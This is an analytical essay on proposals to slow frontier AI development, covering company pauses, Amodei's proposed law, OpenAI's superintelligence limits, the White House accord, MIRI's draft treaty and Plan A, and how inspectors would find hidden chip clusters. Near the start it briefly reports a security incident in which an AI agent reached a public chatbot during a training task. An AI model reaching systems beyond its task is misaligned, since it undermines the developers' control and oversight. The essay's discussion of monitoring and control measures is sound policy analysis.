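OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Altman and Brockman's claim that the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage is plausible, but outsiders can't measure it. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that OpenAI announced even more powerful models in the following months.

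Anthropic slowed down later and for a different reason. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety progress was still unsatisfactory. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

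Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller against METR's estimate. A company that moves twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times last year's progress. It would have to stop for six months to make only as much progress as last year. Anthropic has delayed only the first stage of one model, so it is probably slowing less than this calculation assumes.

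The delay would also cost Anthropic's owners a little over 1% of the company's value, or about $15 billion at the share price on 30 November. This estimate uses the same method as the earlier one for a paid pause, and assumes that all of the company's future profits arrive six weeks late. The true cost could be lower, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, or higher, because its rivals haven't stopped.

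Neither pause was part of a trade. OpenAI didn't ask Anthropic to stop in September, and Anthropic asked for nothing in return for its delay. First OpenAI and then Anthropic slowed down while the other carried on, which was wasteful. If they had slowed down during the same weeks, neither would have fallen behind the other, and each could have spent the same time on safety, though both would still have lost ground to Google, xAI and Meta. An agreement to do this, if their lawyers had allowed it, would have required about the smallest sacrifice of any available bargain, because both companies were going to slow down anyway.

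### A law or a shared standard

Amodei's second essay outlined a law with five parts. Developers would assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and the law would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. The fifth part would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mathur reports that regulators could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

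Giving a regulator the power to stop it would be a much larger concession for Anthropic than accepting evaluators. It would make this concession only if Congress bound its competitors too. Until then Anthropic gives up little under the proposal, although it will find it awkward to oppose such a regulator after publicly asking for one.

Zvi approves of the principles but doubts they would have much force. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

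OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, since even a system aligned with human goals might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

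The two men wrote that they would rather not build superintelligence at all if it meant giving up human control of the future, and they called on other developers to promise the same. As with the old Charter, OpenAI itself would judge whether it was keeping its promise. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they admitted their criteria would take some judgment to apply, and that they thought society, not only the laboratories, should decide how far superintelligence may go. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

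#### The trouble with perplexity

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favor perplexity, combined with other evaluations. They call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece, and before each piece it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If the pieces that actually came next had been given probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

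perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

These scores are hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. One reason is that developers divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides it into four pieces and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Calculating the score per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

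A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses some of the most important improvements. Pachocki also concedes that it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that works on a problem for an hour may solve it even if it predicts ordinary text no better than before. If perplexity set the limit, developers would focus on improvements it doesn't measure.

Perplexity also can't measure how far a model has surpassed people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI became superhuman while it was still bad at most jobs. The thresholds would therefore have to rest mainly on the "other evaluations", which developers would first have to agree on.

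OpenAI gave up commercially sensitive information by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time. But InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

The two proposals would fit together quite well, since Amodei offers a way to enforce thresholds and OpenAI offers a way to start measuring them. Punto Informatico observes that OpenAI's post doesn't mention legislation. OpenAI could agree to support Amodei's law if Anthropic published its own scores on a shared set of tests, so that each company would get something from its main rival that it can't produce alone.

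### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, which could do some of this work. Their talks don't seem to be about slowing down, but a body with its own staff could make a later agreement easier. It could keep a secret set of test passages and problems, run every member's models on them under the same conditions, and publish the results. Those results would be comparable across companies and would replace figures that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

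Nuclear power offers a useful precedent. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realized that one careless operator could ruin the industry. The institute inspects and grades the plants, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute then pressured the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

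So an industry body can be strict with its members, but the nuclear institute was much more effective once the government had shown that it would close a plant. AI developers currently face no such regulator. The institute also included every utility with a reactor, whereas xAI and Meta aren't among the three companies planning the AI body. If only those three had to meet a strict standard, customers would have a reason to try xAI or Meta.

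### The White House accord

The White House brought xAI and Meta into an agreement on 29 September, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

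The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On 3 December officials and company representatives settled some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| What each company promised | Date set on 3 December | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and behavior, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
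| An internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | How large and powerful the team is |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Which auditor, and which tests |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | How to fix what the committee finds |

The accord doesn't limit AI development. A company could meet all these dates while training the largest model its chips allow, as fast as it can. A conscientious board committee might stop a dangerous training run, since it is supposed to make sure that problems are fixed, but the accord doesn't require it to. The lack of limits made the accord easy to sign even for a company that didn't want to slow down. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*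 (2026).

The accord also leaves checking largely to the companies. It doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the six companies' auditors could each apply a different standard. An auditor that a company can replace is in a weak position, and lenient auditors may win more business. Even so, an external auditor is new for some of the six, and Amodei regards the accord as support for measures similar to his own evaluators.

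Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It may still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. If Anthropic announces that it has hired an auditor and set up controls, for example, the statement has to be true. A company could avoid this risk by promising very little, which the accord allows.

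The leaders of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The missing signatures hardly matter for an accord about internal controls, but they would matter for a pause, because Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft and Amazon both rent out the computing power that frontier developers need.

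OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed such a document before, in July 2023, when they gave President Biden voluntary commitments on testing, security and sharing information. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that a review a year later found progress on testing, cybersecurity and watermarks, but found that public reports of what systems can do and ways for outsiders to report problems still needed work. It was unclear whether the pledge had caused the progress. When Trump was about to take office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some said they would, and Anthropic declined to comment.

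### What the government gave, and what it could add

In exchange for signing the accord, the companies got public support for self-regulation from the president, who told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these terms into law, but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

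A government that wanted more from the companies would have to make refusing a deal worse for them. If a company sees a 25% chance of a law that would cost it $100 billion, it should be willing to accept a voluntary limit that costs up to $25 billion, as long as accepting it removes the threat. Trump had no such threat to bargain with, because the companies knew he didn't want new rules. A Democratic Congress could create one, but he could veto the law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. State laws are a more credible threat for now, which may be one reason the industry has often wanted Congress to preempt them.

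The most useful thing a government could offer a worried developer is a guarantee that its competitors will be bound too, because only a government can force xAI or Meta to accept the limit that Anthropic accepts. Permission to coordinate without breaking antitrust law would also help competitors commit to the same limits. Every developer would welcome faster permits and more electricity for data centers, but these would speed up the race once a slowdown ended. Federal contracts would be a better reward, because the government could give them only to companies that kept within the limits and cancel them if a company cheated.

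Because Nvidia signed, the accord could also have been enforced through chip sales. The other five signatories depend on Nvidia's chips to varying degrees. If the accord had required Nvidia to report large sales, and to suspend deliveries to a developer whose auditor had found a serious breach, the government would have had a penalty that takes effect within weeks. Nvidia would have wanted a great deal in return for turning away customers, and Google, which designs its own chips, would have needed separate treatment.

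### Suspicion of the companies' motives

Many people doubt the reasons the companies give for wanting any of this. Some suspect that they talk about danger because it helps to sell shares. The communications scholar Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

The timing of the later events is less suspicious than that of the first essay. Anthropic had already completed its share sale when it announced the delay, so the announcement couldn't raise the price it got for those shares. But the founders still held most of theirs, and the price rose by 15.9% that day. This added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, more than 12 times the rough cost of the delay. The whole rise shouldn't be credited to the delay, because the shares had been swinging wildly since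 the listing. But if investors had thought that a six-week delay would seriously hurt Anthropic, they would probably have sold.

This weakens both the idea that the delay was a great sacrifice and the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. Apparently a leading developer can slow a little without its investors punishing it, though nobody knows how investors would react after six months.

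Another suspicion is that the leading developers want rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit the company it regulates. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. But sincere people can still benefit from the rules they propose. Without calling Amodei a liar, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning and that the company in front gains most if everyone has to slow down.

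The details of Amodei's proposal are evidence against deliberate regulatory capture. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would usually ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. He also writes, and Karpf agrees, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company worth over $1 trillion could still afford licensed testing and embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival, so the law could entrench Anthropic even if nobody intended it to.

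The bluntest objection is that companies worried about AI could stop building it. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks their work makes the problem worse by making it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. The pauses are only a partial answer, because they were too short to show whether either company would accept falling behind.

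Anthropic may face that choice in January. Amodei has said the delay will continue if the company's safety work isn't good enough by then. A long extension would give rivals who were a few months behind in November time to catch up, so it would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the first six weeks. It would also give OpenAI a reason to offer to hold back for as long as Anthropic does, an offer neither company made to the other in the autumn.

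## An agreement between states

If OpenAI did offer to hold back for as long as Anthropic does, both companies would still face developers abroad that had promised nothing. Hassabis and Amodei have both cited China as a reason not to stop. An agreement between governments could remove that reason, because each government can order every developer on its territory to stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a full agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains fifteen articles that governments could adapt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend it against objections in a shorter version for a 2026 conference. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and the next country would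 catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

### What the draft would ban

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form its executive council. Either could veto any decision by the council or the technical body beneath it. Other countries could join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Under the proposal, it would accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

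The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level. Companies could keep running those models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

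Better training methods would steadily weaken a limit on computing, as they would in a contract between companies. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years a training run at the limit could achieve what took 81 times as much computing at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

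Every country would have to bring its larger groups of chips under inspection within 120 days. The draft sets the threshold at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work.

A country that found another one cheating on the agreement would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, it could sabotage the other country's project, seize its chips or bomb the data center, and the other parties would have promised not to retaliate. It could do the same to a country that never joined.

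The agreement would have serious drawbacks, as its proponents admit. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The proponents expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand would probably not sign.

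### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would start with the largest sites, which are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can see the transmission lines, substations and waste heat. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s today. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be difficult to find. To find those, governments would need sales records from chipmakers and server companies. The records don't show where smuggled chips ended up, and the researchers estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

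Each government would then give the technical body a register of its chips, with their locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors could check this register with existing methods, much as American and Russian inspectors checked missiles under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994. They could also track new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also need to monitor.

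It is harder to tell what a declared site is doing. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than answering customers did, so inspectors could require slow cables to make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning may reduce this difference, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors could also select some of the operator's declared jobs, rerun them and compare the results. If they still weren't satisfied, the operator would have to switch the machines off.

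Chips that securely report their own use would make most of these visits unnecessary, but engineers still have to develop them. The MIRI researchers rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chips that could resist tampering by a government. They think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 article about a rival proposal, gives the same one-to-two-year estimate for suitable monitoring equipment. Until then, people would have to be on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off.

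AI progress has made one assumption behind the draft outdated. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. By the autumn of 2026, METR thought that help from AI explained much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Inspectors would now also need to know what the permitted models were being used for, and the authors admit they don't know how hard this would be to monitor.

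A government that meant to cheat would use a secret site, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared ones. They could visit every aluminum smelter to check that it wasn't a disguised data center. They could interview air-conditioning technicians and builders as well as AI researchers, and buy or sell chips undercover to expose smugglers. Spies and satellites would supply further leads, and anyone who reported a violation would be entitled to asylum abroad. Most of these methods exist now, but a useful whistleblower scheme would require governments to change their laws and convince potential whistleblowers that they would be safe.

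The draft has a serious gap at the next step, because the council can call for an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. Its first two members, China and the United States, are the countries most able to cheat, and each could veto an inspection on its own territory. If the council does call for an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these visits, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

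### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. At the low precision that developers often use for training, each chip can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. The time to reach the banned level is

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

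The cluster would draw less than a megawatt, too little to stand out in electricity records. The next table gives the time for clusters of other sizes and the date by which the MIRI researchers want authorities to have found all clusters of each size.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
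| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |

For all but the largest clusters, the target dates roughly match the training times, so a search that kept to schedule would find most clusters before they could finish a banned run. The search could plausibly keep to schedule for companies and universities, which have little reason to defy their own government. A government hiding chips from foreigners would not keep to the schedule, so its 1,000 chips could easily complete a banned run.

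However, the government would gain very little at first by breaking the limit, because the limit is deliberately set well below the dangerous level. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have most of those three years to find the site.

A larger secret stock would leave much less time. Astral Codex Ten reports the rival proposal's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100s, 1.5% would be 75,000, enough to train a large model with 10²⁶ operations in 16 days. The decade therefore depends on how much more computing a secret project would need to get from there to superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

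### Is cheating too easy?

A secret project needs people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, it would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for that year. With 50 people, the chance would be 61%. By this reasoning, a large project would very likely be exposed, and a small one would have difficulty matching what the world's best laboratories were doing before the halt.

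The Soviet Union's record is a reason not to rely on such calculations. The country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up a weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments didn't grasp the program's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. If each of the 500 people had a one in 10,000 chance of talking, instead of one in 100, the project would have a 95% chance of lasting the year undetected. But the convention had no inspectors, and a biological laboratory is much easier to hide than 75,000 chips.

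A government must also expect to gain from cheating before it will cheat. The MIRI researchers think it would gain nothing, because whoever wins a race to superintelligence dies with everyone else. That argument would deter only governments that believe it. A leader who thinks the danger is small would see a chance to dominate the world while rivals held back, and fines or sanctions would hardly matter by comparison. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To deter such a leader, the agreement would need a penalty that stops the project itself.

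### Stopping each other's machines

One way to do this is to give each country the means to shut down the other's chips. The MIRI researchers mention kill switches inside data centers, chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working, and putting data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them. Their own draft doesn't require any of these, but they are central to the rival proposal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives an example in which the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and its chips need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could presumably stop sending the messages if it caught the United States cheating. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

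This solves a problem with sanctions, and with the bonds that companies might post. A country under sanctions keeps its data centers and can finish the project, so it may decide that winning is worth the sanctions. If its rival can switch the data centers off, discovery ends the project. If the project needs 24 months of secret work and inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it each month, the chance of finishing undetected is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Under sanctions alone, the country could still win in many of the 92% of cases in which it is caught.

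The shutdown wouldn't affect hidden chips, which would have no switch. It would still deter a country from using them, because by then its banks, hospitals and army might depend on AI running in the declared data centers. That dependence is also a reason not to sign. China could threaten to turn off American chips during a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States could make the same threat to China. A false alarm could also trigger a shutdown, as could a hacker who stole one side's keys. An independent panel could hold part of each key so that neither government could act alone, but the panel might be slow or divided when a real violation occurred.

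### How the agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers when the limits should be lifted, a question most proposals neglect. It examines earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies the conditions under which restrictions would end because they had succeeded. The agreements mostly set out what a country must do to leave early.

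The gap matters more for AI because a halt also withholds large benefits. If the parties haven't agreed on what they are waiting for, one may decide after a few years that AI is safe enough while another wants to wait for decades. A government that can't leave lawfully may cheat. Developers also have a stake in this, since a five-year delay costs their owners far less than a permanent ban.

Good conditions for ending a halt are hard to write. A date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Expert agreement that researchers know how to control AI is closer to what matters, but governments would argue over which experts to ask. Governments could wait for a long period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the halt could arrange one. Companies would also try to satisfy any condition on paper, whether or not the danger had passed.

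Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for raising them, subject to the governments' approval. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. The notice period is meant to let the parties respond if an outsider suddenly starts to catch up.

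MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms deliberately make leaving almost pointless, but they also make signing much more frightening.

Finke's version is easier to sign, but it is also easier to escape. A known end date recreates the last-round problem that Abraham and her co-authors described at RAND, since every developer would spend the fifth year getting ready to race. Extending the agreement apparently also requires the governments' consent, so a government that was confident of winning could refuse every extension and wait for the agreement to end. The parties could reduce the danger by raising the limits in small steps, which Finke also envisions,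 so that nobody gains much by being first on a particular day.

### Plan A

The rival proposal is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* is a detailed story about how the world could go well, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than one year.

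Plan A would slow AI development, while the MIRI draft would stop it. Under Plan A, each country would move its chips to sites that the other could audit. Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would continue to train models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments would jointly raise. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and use systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

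The paper rejects a long halt partly because any agreement would probably decay. It argues that treaties collapse, secret projects make progress, and cheaper chips and better methods eventually make the technology impossible to police. If this is right, a halt that lasted decades might end just when cheating had become easiest. The MIRI researchers share the worry about better methods and would therefore ban research into them. They also doubt that anybody could trust near-superhuman systems to do the safety work.

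Forethought raises a different objection, which it calls dry tinder. If countries hold back AI research while computing power piles up, a breakdown of the deal could lead to much faster progress than if they had never signed it. Suppose AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction without a deal, 2% under a successful one and 50% if the deal breaks down. The deal reduces the risk only if its chance of breaking down is below about 17%. If the risk without a deal is instead 99%, almost any deal is worth trying. The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem is to make sure that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal failed.

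### Altman's forum

Altman proposed a much looser arrangement in the *Financial Times*. According to a summary in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an international forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would lead | The United States and China | The United States and China | The United States |
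| What would happen to training | It stops above a low limit | It continues below a rising ceiling | It continues, subject to certification |
| Main pressure to comply | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Each side can halt the other's chips | Loss of access to models and markets |

Altman's approach is the easiest to begin, because the United States could start with its allies and without having to count every chip. It would give the United States leverage over a country that needs American AI and can't build its own, but much less over China. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so the United States could threaten to withhold only what China expects to have within a year. Access to the American market is worth more to China, but Washington already restricts much of China's technology trade.

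The forum would also give the United States a reason not to slow down. Access to American models is a useful reward only while they are better than everyone else's, and a long pause would erase that advantage. The forum seems a promising way to spread safety standards, but to stop a race with China it would probably need China as a founder, and China is unlikely to join a body that the United States leads.

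### What Washington and Beijing would want

China is behind, so it has an obvious reason to accept a halt or an equal ceiling. Astral Codex Ten points out that an enforced tie would improve its position, and that its leaders also worry about social disruption and loss of control. The MIRI draft would generally let members buy AI chips from one another, which China has wanted for years. This would undo much of the American export ban, although purchases of chipmaking machines would still need American consent. In return, China would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites, and it might reasonably suspect them of choosing targets for a later attack.

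The United States would give up more. It would surrender its lead and let its main rival buy better chips in return for inspections and a promise. A president who believed that "whoever wins AI wins" would consider this a terrible trade. One who expected the lead to last only months, and feared that the winner couldn't control what it built, might think the lead was worth very little. Plan A would let American companies keep earning money from better models each year, so Washington could probably persuade voters and investors to accept it more easily than the proposed halt.

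The two countries could divide the concessions into steps. The United States might allow a fixed number of chips into China for every large data center that China opened to inspectors, and halt the shipments if the inspections stopped. Each side would then risk only one step at a time. Allowing chips into China conflicts with Amodei's plan, which relies on denying China chips to preserve the American lead.

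The governments have at least started to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a broader title that could cover almost any AI topic. The MIRI researchers imagine a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations, moves to secure channels and exchanges of information, and reaches negotiated limits in the third stage. The September announcement fits the first two stages. The incident channel could be useful even if the talks go no further, because a government under attack by a swarm of AI agents needs to know quickly whether another government sent them.

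### Who would control the controllers

Inspectors who can find every large group of chips, and officials who can forbid research, would have great power. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop whoever set Plan A's ceiling from using it to create and profit from artificial shortages. Another imagined agents hunting for illegal data centers the way the American immigration service hunts for people. A third quoted an argument that guarding against superintelligence requires central control, while guarding against ordinary abuses of AI requires spreading power more widely. If superintelligence isn't close, the agreement would lead to ordinary abuses of AI without averting any danger from superintelligence.

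Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, they think between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and they suggest limiting officials' authority and making their work transparent. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't persuade someone who thinks the danger is decades away, because that person would be accepting new police powers long before they were needed.

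The draft treaty also concentrates power in a few states. Only the executive council can amend it, and the council begins with two members, the United States and China. Brazil, for example, could sign the treaty and later find that those two countries had changed it without its consent. If Brazil then left, it would have to give up its large clusters. A better version would give other members a vote on amendments, require the reasons for every inspection to be published, and let companies and researchers appeal to a court that neither government controls. The court should be able to award damages quickly, but not to delay the shutdown of machines that are still running.

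### From a bargain to an order

Once an agreement becomes national law, a developer has to stop whether or not its board agrees, so it can no longer offer to stop in exchange for something. Its engineers can't continue the work at a competitor, its directors don't have to justify the decision to shareholders, and antitrust law is no longer an obstacle. Amodei's objection that a pause is infeasible would also be much weaker, although he could still argue that a pause is undesirable.

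Companies would do most of their bargaining before the law passed, lobbying for high limits, generous exemptions and a long delay before the rules took effect. Governments would need their help to find chips and design inspections, which would give the companies some influence. Companies would have more to negotiate over under Plan A, since somebody would have to decide which of them could train models just below the ceiling and how much computing power each could use.

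A worldwide halt would also hurt a developer much less than stopping alone, because no rival could take its customers with a better model. Prices would probably fall as other companies' models reached the same limit, so the developer's income from existing models would shrink, but it wouldn't disappear in a few months as it might if the developer stopped alone.

The owners' right to compensation under American law is doubtful. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property that it takes for public use, and the MIRI researchers suggest using this power to gather chips into monitored sites. But an order to stop using property in a certain way may not count as a taking. In 1942 the government closed gold mines that weren't essential to the war, to free their miners and equipment for use elsewhere. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing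 because it hadn't taken possession of the mines. The government did have to pay a coal company whose mine it seized during a labor dispute in 1943.

By that reasoning, the government would owe Anthropic money if it took the company's chips, but probably not if it only banned the next training run. Anthropic could argue that the ban destroyed profits its investors reasonably expected, and courts do consider such expectations. But its case would be weak, because it would still have a valuable business and has asked for a law that could block dangerous training.

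The government might be wise to pay for some things even if it didn't have to. Paying owners of small clusters a fair price would bring hidden chips into the open. The draft also suggests cheap electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored site, and payment for broken chips so that nobody secretly repairs them. Paying researchers is even more important, because they could take their skills to a country outside the agreement. The United States and other countries faced this problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and from 1994 they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year for five years would cost $25 billion, less than 1% of the lowest estimate for buying OpenAI and Anthropic.

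Paying shareholders for their expected profits would be much less sensible. It could cost trillions of dollars and, like a standing offer to buy developers out, would draw more money into AI. A government could announce early that it would pay for chips and staff but not for expected profits, and lower its offer for chips every month until the law took effect. Companies that shut down early would then be paid more than those that spent the time fighting the law.
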